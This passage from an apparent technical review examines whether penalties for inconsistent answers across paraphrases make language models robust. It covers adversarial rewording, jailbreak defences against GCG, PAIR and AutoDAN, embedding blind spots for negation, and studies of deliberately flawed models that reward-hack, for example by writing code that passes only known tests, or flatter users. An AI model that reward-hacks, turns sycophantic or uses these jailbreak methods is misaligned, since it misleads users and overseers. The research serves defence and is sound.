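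Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Ten paraphrases of each of 1,000 questions also make 10,000 pairs, but if all the paraphrases of a question behaved alike, they would count as only 1,000 independent pairs. The limit on the mean would then be 0.049, and by Markov's inequality up to 9.7% of pairs could have a TV of 0.5 or more. The calculations also assume that the trainer can measure each TV exactly, which is easy for one-token answers but not for long replies. They cover only pairs from the same source of prompts, the same paraphrase generator and the same filter.

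Random rewording would often be enough to make the model fail, and someone who wants it to fail won't choose wordings at random. If 4.4% of the rewordings of a request made the model misbehave, 50 random rewordings would include at least one that did about 90% of the time. If the share were 0.03%, a program that tried 10,000 random rewordings would find one about 95% of the time.

*SECA* (Liang, Peng et al., 2025) searched for rewordings that keep a question's meaning but lead to false answers. It used 347 MMLU questions on which every target model gave the right option the highest probability. A trial succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and a judge found that its explanation was false or misrepresented the question. The table gives the share of questions with at least one success in 30 trials.

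| Model | Original wording | Wording found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

The original wording led to so many false answers partly because each model had 30 chances to give an unlikely answer. For GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, the original wording usually succeeded on fewer than 10% of the questions in a subject, and the search raised that share by at least 20 percentage points in most subjects. The gains were smaller in subjects that rely on recall, such as law. The successful wordings were generally longer and more varied in vocabulary than the originals.

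Some of the successful rewordings probably changed the question. Liang and colleagues report no errors of equivalence, but they counted errors with the same model that had filtered the rewordings, so the count was bound to be zero. When two people checked a sample, one agreed with 77% of the model's acceptances and the other with 68%. If 30% of the successes against Qwen were faulty, the rest would still cover about 26% of questions, well above the 10% for the original wording. However, a rewording that changes the right answer is more likely to count as a success, so the faulty share could be higher than 30%.

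These models had no smoothness training, so the results don't measure how well a penalty would protect against such a search, but they show that a model can answer the usual wording correctly and still fail on many rewordings that such a search can find. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends the search to open-ended questions. One version needs only the model's replies, so a developer could not prevent it just by withholding the probabilities.

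### Long replies

Small differences between next-token distributions can add up to a large difference between replies. Suppose the TV for two prompts is at most 0.01 at every token, whatever the model has written so far. The two replies can then be sampled with shared randomness so that, as long as they have matched so far, their next tokens match with probability at least 0.99. They stay identical for 200 tokens with probability at least 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The TV between the distributions of 200-token replies is therefore at most about 0.87, which guarantees very little.

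The difference can be that large. If the model inserts a particular word with probability 0.01 at each position after one prompt and never after the other, the word appears in 87% of 200-token replies to the first prompt and in none to the second. But the same TV per token can produce a much smaller difference. Suppose the model chooses between two synonyms at each position, with probabilities 0.50 and 0.50 after one prompt and 0.51 and 0.49 after the other. The TV per token is again 0.01, but the TV between whole replies is only about 0.11.

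KL divergence distinguishes these two cases. It is about 0.0002 per token for the synonyms, but for the inserted word it is about 0.01 in one direction and infinite in the other. By the chain rule, the divergences at each token add up, so a KL of 0.001 per token gives 0.2 over 200 tokens. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), then limits the TV between whole replies to √0.1, or about 0.32. At a single token, a KL of 0.001 allows a TV of up to 0.022, which is looser than the 0.01 in the first calculation. The limit for the whole reply is still tighter because it grows with the square root of the length.

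Even so, the limit reaches 1 at 2,000 tokens and guarantees nothing for longer replies, which are common from models that reason before answering. Guaranteeing a TV below 0.05 for a 2,000-token reply would require a KL below 0.0000025 per token. The guarantee is stronger for behaviours determined early in the reply. If the first ten tokens determine whether the model refuses, a KL of 0.001 per token limits the change in the refusal rate to 0.07, however long the reply is.

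### Deterministic decoding

With deterministic decoding, a small TV does not guarantee that users see the same answer for both wordings, because a small change in probabilities can reverse a near-tie. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.501 and "no" 0.499 for one wording, and the reverse for a paraphrase, the TV between the two distributions is only 0.002. Users still see opposite answers, so the TV after decoding is 1.

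The rule that further processing preserves the guarantee applies to programs that receive a sampled reply, not to deterministic decoding. Deterministic decoding works on the probabilities themselves, and its output changes abruptly when two tokens swap ranks.

A flip is impossible if the leading token is ahead by more than 2ε, because its probability can fall by at most ε and any other token's can rise by at most ε. With ε = 0.01, a lead of more than 0.02 is enough. To rule out flips throughout a long reply, though, every token needs such a lead. If 2% of tokens had leads of 0.02 or less, independently of one another, about 98% of 200-token replies would contain at least one. Many flips would only replace a word with a synonym, but the model would then continue from different text.

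Random sampling can also magnify a difference. Software often divides the logits by a number called the temperature before it samples, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.1, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 become 0.60 and 0.40. If a paraphrase reverses the two probabilities, the TV is 0.20 instead of 0.02. The trainer should therefore measure differences at the settings that users will get, and count changed answers if those settings are deterministic.

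### Voting over altered prompts

Randomised smoothing makes a system's decisions less sensitive while it is running, and it doesn't require a penalty in training. The system alters a prompt at random many times, gets a decision on each copy, and takes a vote. *CluCERT* (2025) defines the smoothed classifier g in terms of the original classifier f:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P[f(T(x)) = c]

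Here T(x) is a randomly altered copy of x. *CluCERT* alters text by replacing some of its words with similar ones.

The vote shares change smoothly even when f does not. If the distributions of altered copies of two prompts are within a total variation distance of η, then no label's vote share can differ by more than η, because a vote share is the probability that a copy receives that label, and total variation distance bounds the difference in the probability of any event. This holds however the model works, but it requires knowing η, which is possible when T hides tokens at random but not when T asks a language model for a paraphrase.

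Robey (2025), in *SmoothLLM*, describes a defence against jailbreaks that alters characters at random. This breaks up attacks that depend on an exact string, but it also damages ordinary prompts. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, therefore tried changes that roughly preserve meaning. Their method, SemanticSmooth, has these steps:

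1. Make ten copies of the prompt and have the model alter each one. It can correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate into French, summarise, paraphrase, or change the layout.
2. Generate a reply to each copy.
3. Have a judge model decide whether each reply complies or refuses.
4. Return a random reply from the majority side.

A small trained network chooses the alterations for each prompt. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded. GCG adds a nonsensical string to the request, PAIR has another model rewrite it persuasively, and PromptRS refines a jailbreak by random search. The last two rows give scores on ordinary tasks.

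| Test | Vicuna-13B alone | With SemanticSmooth | GPT-3.5 alone | With SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 97.3 | 4.0 | 53.3 | 4.0 |
| PAIR | 93.7 | 22.0 | 76.0 | 6.7 |
| PromptRS | 94.7 | 28.7 | 85.3 | 5.3 |
| Replies preferred to an older model's | 86.9 | 84.4 | 94.8 | 87.3 |
| Following instructions | 46.8 | 44.2 | 64.3 | 59.4 |

The version of SmoothLLM that swaps characters stopped GCG attacks on Vicuna slightly better, with 2.7% succeeding. But 50% of PAIR attacks still succeeded, and the preference score fell to 58.7.

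The attacks in the table were prepared against the undefended models. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Ji and colleagues also let attackers work directly against the defended model. PAIR then succeeded against the defended Vicuna 34% of the time, compared with 20% for attacks prepared in advance. For AutoDAN, an attack that evolves handwritten jailbreaks, the rates were 42% and 26%. The test used only 50 harmful requests, so each one changes a rate by two percentage points, but both rates were higher for direct attacks, as one would expect when an attacker can search for the remaining failures.

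The protection seems to come partly from changing the prompt's content. PAIR succeeded against Vicuna 26.7% of the time when the only alteration was summarising, and 56.7% when it was spelling correction. A summary can drop the fictional story that makes a harmful request look acceptable. It can also drop details that an ordinary user wanted, and Vicuna's preference score fell to 63.1 with summaries, compared with 81.9 with spelling correction.

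Voting also makes the more common decision even more likely. If each altered copy of a harmful prompt gets a compliant reply with probability 0.4, a majority of ten copies complies 17% of the time, rising to 63% if the probability is 0.6. An attacker who can push the probability past one half gains from the vote.

SemanticSmooth has no robustness certificate, and it needs about 30 model calls for each prompt: ten to alter copies of the prompt, ten to reply to them and ten to judge the replies. Running the calls in parallel reduces the delay but not the computation.

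### A proof for a few changed tokens

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim to provide a certificate with a method called Certified Semantic Smoothing. The method hides a random selection of the user's tokens from the model but leaves the system's own instructions and formatting intact. The model decides from the remaining tokens whether to refuse or comply. The method repeats this with many random selections and takes the more common decision. To make this workable, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on prompts with tokens hidden at random.

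Suppose that a prompt has N tokens, the system keeps k of them, and an attacker changes r. The probability that the kept tokens include none of the changed ones is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Whenever this happens, the model receives exactly the same input as before and makes the same decision. The attacker can therefore affect at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes. The winning side's share can fall by that much and the other side's can rise by that much, so the decision is safe if the winner's lead exceeds 2(1 − ρ).

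The paper's proof establishes this condition, but its theorem states a weaker one, that the lead must exceed 1 − 2ρ. The difference invalidates the main results, which use copies that keep 70% of the tokens, so a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies. If the model refused every copy without that token and complied with every copy that contained it, the vote would go from unanimous refusal to 70% compliance. No valid certificate can rule this out from the votes on the original prompt alone.

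A lead can't exceed 1, so a certificate requires ρ to be above one half. The table compares the most changes that this condition allows, for prompts of any length, with the radius that Cheng and colleagues report. The radius is the number of changed tokens that a certificate supposedly covers.

| Tokens kept | Most changes the proof can cover | Median radius reported | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
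| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 68.3% |

The theorem's mistaken condition doesn't account for all the reported figures either. With 70% of the tokens kept and 100,000 samples, it would allow at most seven changes, but the paper's main comparison gives an average radius of 14.6 against GCG. The paper's figures for ordinary ability, which it says it measures with MMLU, are also inconsistent. With 70% of the tokens kept, the main comparison gives 94.1%, while the table above gives 67.9%.

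A valid certificate for six changes would reduce the model's MMLU score to little more than the 25% expected from guessing. A designer could avoid most of this loss by using the votes only to decide whether the model should refuse, and otherwise having it answer from the full prompt. The certificate would then cover the decision to refuse but not the content of the answer.

The measured effect on attacks doesn't depend on the proof. With 70% of the tokens kept, GCG's success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and AutoDAN's fell from 72.1% to 1.5%. These results are promising but, like those for SemanticSmooth, they are evidence about particular attacks.

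The number of samples needed for certification depends on how precisely the vote shares must be known. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 samples and about 450 GPU-hours for their full set of certificates. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that certification usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, and describes this as impractical for large models. Certifying a small number of changes could take far fewer. With 10% of the tokens kept, 14 unanimous votes would be enough to certify one change at 99.9% confidence, and about 310 would also be enough to certify six changes in a 100-token prompt.

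The proof also assumes that the attacker replaces tokens without moving the others. Cheng and colleagues consider insertions and deletions too, but their proof compares the prompts position by position, so one inserted word can count as many changes. Even the GCG strings in Ji and colleagues' experiments were 20 tokens long, more than three times the largest number of changes in the table that the proof can cover.

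### Knowledge continuity

Like certificates for edited characters, those for changed tokens miss most paraphrases. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, measure distance inside the model instead. For an example x with a known correct answer, they define its volatility at a chosen layer as

average over other examples x′ of |loss(x) − loss(x′)| / distance between h(x) and h(x′)

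Here h is the model's internal vector at that layer, and the average includes only examples whose output differs from that of x. A model is ε-knowledge continuous if its average volatility over the data is below ε. Average volatility resembles the average ratio of output change to input change, but it uses the change in loss instead of the change in the output distribution.

Sun and colleagues derive a guarantee from it for inputs whose internal vectors lie within a distance δ of a very small reference set. The share of these inputs whose loss differs from that of other examples by more than η, on average, is at most εδ/η. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and η = 1, that share is 5%. The proof uses Markov's inequality, so it leaves the same gap between the average and the worst case as the calculation for sampled pairs. Sun and colleagues say that their definition ignores atypical examples, even volatile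 ones. They see this as an advantage, because many points in a model's internal space correspond to no real text. But the atypical examples are the ones that matter to an overseer worried about a deliberate search.

Volatility can also be low when a model's answers still depend on wording. If a model gives two paraphrases internal vectors that are far apart, dividing the difference in loss by that large distance gives a small ratio, even if the model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. Doubling the vectors at a layer and halving the weights applied to them would halve the volatility without changing any output. Because volatility is based on loss, it can miss a switch between two wrong answers with the same loss, even if one is much more dangerous.

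Volatility was useful as a training penalty. Sun and colleagues added λ times the volatility of a randomly chosen layer to the task loss when training BERT, GPT-2 and T5 to classify film reviews. They then tested the models against TextFooler, an attack that substitutes similar words.

| Model | Accuracy on original reviews, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
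| BERT | 93.6%, 94.8% | 47.9%, 75.1% |
| GPT-2 | 93.6%, 94.9% | 63.9%, 87.8% |
| T5 | 93.7%, 94.9% | 53.9%, 89.3% |

The penalty also needs no search for bad inputs, which made training up to twice as fast as training on TextFooler's own examples. The penalty helped much less on a set of difficult inference questions, where BERT's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 45.6% in the first round and T5's fell from 46.0% to 44.3% in the third. Across a range of models, average volatility explained 35% of the variation in how often TextFooler succeeded. Volatility could therefore help an overseer decide which models to test first, but it is too weak a predictor to replace the tests.

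## When a small change of wording should change the answer

Guaranteeing similar outputs for two prompts is harmful when the prompts need different answers. Adding "not" reverses the answer to a yes-or-no question. Changing "Australia" to "Austria" in a question about a country's capital changes the answer from Canberra to Vienna. For most adults, 500 mg of paracetamol is a safe dose and 5,000 mg is not. In Python, deleting one character changes 7 <= 7, which is true, to 7 < 7, which is false.

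Such pairs set a minimum for L. Let q and q′ be the correct output distributions for two prompts at distance d, and let Δ be the distance between q and q′. The model's own distributions are p and p′. If the output distance D obeys the triangle inequality, as TV does, then

Δ ≤ D(q, p) + D(p, p′) + D(p′, q′)

The first and last terms are the model's errors on the two prompts. If the model keeps within the limit, the middle term is at most L·d, so

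total error ≥ Δ − L·d

Both answers can be right only if L is at least Δ/d. For a question and its negation, Δ is 1. If d is 0.08, as assumed in the Canberra example, L must be at least 12.5. With L = 5, the errors add up to at least 0.60, so the model must answer at least one of the two questions wrongly with probability 0.30 or more. More data or a larger model can't lower this bound, because it depends only on Δ, L and d.

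A large L also allows different answers to paraphrases, because with L = 12.5 the limit has no effect on paraphrases more than 0.08 apart. The regularisation therefore works only if d places prompts that need different answers much farther apart than paraphrases.

### What embedding distance misses

In *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026) took 500 excerpts from *Dracula* and a book about computer hackers, and replaced one to three words in each with either synonyms or random words. In one excerpt, "good relations" became "right relations" in the synonym version and "than relations" in the random version. They averaged each text's token vectors and compared the averages by cosine similarity. The synonym and random versions got almost the same scores. The excerpts had 46 words on average, so changing a single word has little effect on the average vector.

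Qureshi and colleagues propose a different measure. It divides the largest distance between matching token vectors before the model processes the text by the largest distance afterwards. This ratio separated synonyms from random words much more clearly, but it requires texts with the same number of tokens, and the experiment did not include negations or numbers. Computing the ratio with the model being trained would also be risky. If the model was too sensitive to an edit, the ratio would be low, which counts as a large difference in meaning, so the penalty would permit the sensitivity.

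Cao (2025) tested negation in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated nearly equivalent, the embeddings put the first sentence closer to its own negation than to the second sentence in about 23% of cases, averaged over several models. One pair was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". A widely used embedding model put the paraphrase at a distance of 0.12 from the first sentence and the negation at 0.04. Allowing opposite answers to the first sentence and its negation requires L = 25, which places no limit on how much the answer can change for the paraphrase.

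This problem is worse in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence saying that research grants "may be available" with a copy saying that they "may very well be available". The two have a cosine similarity of 0.96, which rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated.

Frias (2026) argues in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but rephrase it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, and a full rewrite shared about 6%. Frias examined a program that compares embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning, and the program approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug", at an embedding distance of 0.039. The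 program's scores were worst for changes from "must" to "should" and for altered quantities, rather than for negation.

The embeddings did contain some of the missing information. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the best two of nine set-ups ranked the paraphrase as more similar in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But the best threshold for separating the two changed a lot with word overlap, so a single L would not suit both heavily and lightly reworded prompts. The experiments were small, with ten pairs of each type per task and one annotator.

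Numbers and names cause similar trouble. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could match texts on numerical details, and their average accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that, for 19 of 24 models, the similarity of two numbers' embeddings depended more on how the numbers were written than on their values. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared each text with a faithful rewrite and a near-copy that changed one fact, such as replacing magnesium with beryllium. A small embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of 8,327 cases, though the test was unusually hard because the faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals.

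### Language models that ignore a "not"

Language models can be too insensitive to changes of wording even without a smoothness penalty. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The negated questions are odd, and a model may sometimes have treated the "not" as a mistake, although the researchers screened the questions for ambiguity.

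When a question was negated, models were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how negation works inside the models. Negation weakens the retrieval of the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as Paris. When a model wrongly repeats its answer, both shifts still occur but are too weak to change it. A penalty that treated the negated question as a near-paraphrase would weaken both shifts further.

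Training can produce the same fault by strengthening one answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) examined models edited to store a new fact, for example that the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux is English. The models also confidently completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

### Excessive invariance in image models

Image recognition researchers had already named this failure. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them to choose among 1,000 categories, and ignores the rest. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images mostly looked like the second image, but the classifier gave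 them exactly the same probabilities as the first. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training, which rewards a classifier for finding enough features to predict the label but not for using the others.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training a classifier for robustness can make it more likely to keep its answer when a small change should alter it. They altered handwritten digits to make people read them as different digits, changing no pixel's brightness by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the altered digits that people relabelled, an ordinary classifier gave the new label 51% of the time, and five robust classifiers did so between 8% and 27% of the time.

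One classifier was certified to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change within a set distance. It agreed with people on only 12% of 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand. The proof was sound, but it relied on the assumption that no change within that distance could turn one digit into another.

They also proved that a perfect distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. If a distance always put inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different ones, anyone with one labelled example of each class could classify a new input by finding the nearest example. For prompts, this means the distance sometimes has to depend on the answers. "Is 7,919 prime?" and "Is 7,917 prime?" need opposite answers, but nobody can tell that from the wording. An imperfect distance can still be useful, since recognising a paraphrase is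 often much easier than answering the question.

### Equivalence depends on the task

Jacobsen and colleagues classify changes using an oracle, a person or rule that gives the right answer for the task. A change is irrelevant, or a "nuisance", if the oracle's answer stays the same, and "semantic" if the answer changes. The same edit can therefore be a nuisance in one task and semantic in another.

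A change of tone should change some answers but not others. "What is 15% of 80?" and "I'm hopeless at this, what's 15% of 80?" both have the answer 12, so a tutor's arithmetic should not depend on the student's phrasing. But someone who writes "I failed my exam" in distress needs a different reply from someone who writes it as a joke. A penalty that put all changes of tone at distance zero would train a model to respond to both in the same way. In a related failure, a model needlessly refuses a harmless request, responding as it would to a harmful one with similar wording.

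A general-purpose embedding has to serve tasks with conflicting needs. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" concern the same condition, a collapsed lung, so a search engine should treat them as similar. But for a clear X-ray, the right answer to the first question is no and to the second is yes. Cao therefore gives more weight to the embedding dimensions that best distinguish negations from paraphrases, but only in tasks where negation matters.

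Omissions raise a different difficulty, because a distance is the same in both directions and so can't represent an implication that runs only one way. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" implies "A person is reaching up", but the second sentence doesn't imply the first. Dropping the shirt should change the answer to a question about clothing, but not to one about the person's movements.

### Chains of small edits

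The limits on how much the output may change after each small edit add up over a series of edits. Suppose a club admits people aged 18 and over, and users ask a model whether someone of a given age may join. Going from age 8 to age 28 one year at a time takes twenty edits. If each edit has a distance of 0.05 and L = 1, the outputs for the first and last questions may differ by 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the probability of "yes" can rise from 0 to 1.

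However, the change has to be gradual. Between 17 and 18, where the right answer reverses, the probability of yes can rise by only 0.05, so the errors on those two questions add up to at least 0.95. The model could say yes with probability 0.475 at 17 and 0.525 at 18, and be nearly certain only at ages about ten years or more from the threshold. This would suit a question about a risk that rises steadily with age, but a rule with a threshold needs L = 20.

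Strict invariance, by contrast, requires the same answer for an 8-year-old as for a 28-year-old if a chain of questions links the two ages and a judge puts each question at distance zero from the next. The same applies to the chain of doses from 400 mg to 800 mg.

The training data can form chains by accident. If one faulty paraphrase links a question about alarms to a question about calendar entries, the invariance term reaches zero only when every paraphrase of both questions gets the same output. Generating each paraphrase from the original prompt, instead of rewording earlier rewordings, reduces drift within a group but doesn't remove faulty links between groups.

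### Collapse to a constant answer

A model that gives the same output for every prompt has a smoothness penalty of zero. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) produced such a model while working on *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They studied MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, it gave a clear yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" but a slight no to "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing.

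Their first attempt trained a small set of added weights to reduce the KL divergence, averaged over both directions, between the answers to such paraphrases. Within one pass through the data, the model was answering "Yes" to every question. Its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, because "Yes" was the correct answer to half the test questions. The collapsed model would have scored 90% on a test set where 90% of the answers were yes, so a trainer should check for collapse on a set with equal numbers of yes and no answers.

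Adding an ordinary loss for wrong answers prevented the collapse. The table compares how the original model and the model trained with both loss terms answered 500 pairs of X-ray questions. A flip is a change of answer between a question and its paraphrase. PadChest is a Spanish collection of X-rays that was not used in training.

| Test | Flips before | Flips after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
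|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training, 158 questions | 14.6% | 4.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| PadChest, 250 questions | 13.6% | 7.8% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

The trained model said yes to 76 of the 158 questions and no to 82, close to the true split of 79 each. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on correct answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the consistency term.

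A fixed target also discourages the model from collapsing to one reply for every prompt. When the targets are the model's original answers, as in BCT, a constant reply matches only some of them and incurs a loss on the rest. With a symmetric penalty and no correct answers, a constant reply incurs no loss. Heavy penalties made the LipsLev text classifiers nearly constant, even though their training included a task loss.

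### A better semantic distance

One way to address these problems is to train the embedding model itself. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences. They trained an embedding model to put "I will probably go to school" closer to "I will go to school" than "I will not go to school". On a test that requires ranking two documents correctly for each of two contrasting queries, the model's score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, where guessing gives 25%. Its average score on general tests fell from 58.8 to 57.1, with a larger drop on document retrieval, from 43.1 to 35.8.

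Adeola also trained an embedding model, using the faithful rewrites and the near-copies with changed facts. The table shows how both kinds of training would affect a smoothness penalty. The first two rows use an illustration from Truong and colleagues, in which the original sentence is "Global warming is real", the altered one calls global warming a hoax, and the paraphrase says there is no doubt that it is real. The other rows use Adeola's average distances. The fourth column gives the smallest L that allows completely different answers to the original and altered texts. The last column gives how much the outputs for paraphrases can differ under that L, and a value of 1 or more means that L doesn't limit the difference.

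| Embedding model | Distance to altered text | Distance to paraphrase | Smallest L | Limit for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, before | 0.19 | 0.22 | 5.3 | 1.16 |
| Truong and colleagues, after | 0.61 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Adeola, before | 0.008 | 0.173 | 123 | 21 |
| Adeola, after | 0.051 | 0.018 | 20 | 0.35 |

Training made it possible to choose an L that allows a different answer for the altered text while still limiting how much the answer changes for the paraphrase. But the averages overstate how well Adeola's model does, because in 71% of individual cases it still placed the near-copy closer to the original than it placed the faithful rewrite. The model also became worse at tasks where one text contains only part of another's information. When a classifier used its embeddings to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 71% to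 53%.

Frias tried to repair the distance measure with a rule that combined embedding similarity and word overlap. Frias fitted the rule to one set of examples and tested it on two others. Its balanced accuracy was 75% on one test set but only 53% on the other, which came from a separate writing session; guessing gives 50%. Switching to a better embedding model didn't help either. A distance that works on one set of texts may therefore fail on another.

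### Pairs whose answers must differ

Another reply is to include pairs that need different answers and penalise the model for giving them similar outputs, with a term such as max(0, Δ − D). This term is zero once the distance D between the outputs is at least Δ. It doesn't specify what the new answer should be, and experiments by Yoon and colleagues show why that matters.

The paper's own method, ALiT, starts from the shift in logits that negation already causes and multiplies it by a factor β. Suppose the logits for Madrid and Paris are 10 and 6 for the original question, and 8 and 7 for the negated one. Negation has moved them by −2 and +1, which isn't enough to change the answer. With β = 2, the movements are −4 and +2, so the target logits are 6 and 8 and the answer changes to Paris. ALiT uses the smallest β that puts an alternative ahead by a margin. This margin is larger when the model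 was more confident in its original answer. A second term keeps the outputs for the original questions close to what they were.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from one dataset and tested it on five others. Variety is the share of replies that differ from the most common one.

| Training | Answer changed under negation | New answer of the right kind | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
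| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuning on prepared answers | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Making the original answer less likely | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Preference training | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The last two methods almost always changed the answer, but nearly half the new answers were of the wrong kind, such as something other than a city. Fine-tuning on prepared answers made the model rely on a few stock replies. ALiT avoided both problems, and the model's average score on four general tests fell by only 0.4 points. This is good evidence that training on contrasting pairs can restore sensitivity to negation. But it comes from one model, and the training did not penalise sensitivity to paraphrases, so it doesn't establish that a model can learn to respond to negation and ignore paraphrasing at the same time.

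### A modest penalty weight

A small λ lets the model break the limit when the right answers require it. Suppose that two nearby prompts need opposite answers and the model answers each correctly with probability p. The TV between its outputs is 2p − 1, so while the hinge is positive the loss for the pair is

−log p + λ(2p − 1 − L·d)

The first term is the average task loss. The slope of the whole expression with respect to p is −1/p + 2λ. If λ is 0.5 or less, the loss keeps falling until p = 1, so the model answers both prompts correctly despite the penalty. If λ is 0.8 and L·d is 0.2, the loss is lowest at p = 0.625, so the penalty makes the model wrong 37.5% of the time. With KL divergence in place of TV, even a small λ keeps p below 1, because KL grows without limit as the two answers become certain.

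This protection depends on having the right answer to each prompt in the training data. If the data include only the original question, no task loss penalises a wrong answer to its negation, and even a small λ can make that answer more like the answer to the original.

There is little experimental evidence for a modest weight. Sadanandan and Behzadan settled on equal weights after preliminary runs, reporting that less weight on accuracy risked partial collapse and more weight reduced the gain in consistency, but they give no figures. The best value will vary with the model and the distance, so a trainer can keep some pairs that need different answers out of training and lower λ if the model begins to answer both wordings in a pair the same way. Someone other than the designer of the distance should write those pairs, because Frias's rule did well on one set of texts and little better than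 guessing on another.

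## Effects on models that already misbehave

A smoothness penalty falls as a model's outputs become more similar across wordings, whether or not those outputs are good. If a model endorses a user's wrong answer with probability 0.95 under every wording, the penalty is zero, so it does nothing to correct this behaviour.

Misbehaviour that varies with wording does incur a penalty, but the penalty may not make it rarer. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.1 under three others, an average of 0.3. If a symmetric penalty moves all four probabilities to 0.3, the model cheats as often as before. The cheating disappears only if the training target excludes it, for example because the trainer uses the reply that is most likely under most of the wordings as the target for all four. The same rule would raise the probability of a behaviour from 0.6 under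 every wording to 1. BCT takes its target from the clean prompt, so it would spread the cheating to the other three wordings if the clean prompt were the one with probability 0.9.

### Tests on deliberately flawed models

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, measured what consistency training does to models that already misbehave. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and presented the results at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to produce 108 flawed ones. Each had one of four faults:

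- Reward hacking: scoring well by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. One trick was to write code that works only on the known test cases.
- Emergent misalignment: giving harmful replies on many subjects after training on one narrow kind, here risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy: confirming a user's wrong answer. The models learned this from about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was right and the reply confirmed it.
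- Spurious correlation: rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.

Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured each fault again. In five of them, the model writes new replies and trains on them. These methods choose or improve the replies using the model's own confidence, a separate ranking model, agreement between answer formats, the model's revision of a draft, or the model's score for its own reply. The other two methods are BCT and ACT. In the table, the share of runs in which the rate fell covers all seven methods. The average change covers only the five that train on new replies, for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

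| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which the rate fell | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63.4% | −9.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 71.9% | −1.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 49.7% | −0.3 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 24.7% | +4.2 |

The direction of these effects is clearer than their size. With the separate ranking model, reward hacking fell by an average of 27.7 points, but the standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points. Sycophancy didn't necessarily rise in the other 75% of runs, because they include any in which it stayed the same. It can't rise in a model that already confirms every wrong answer.

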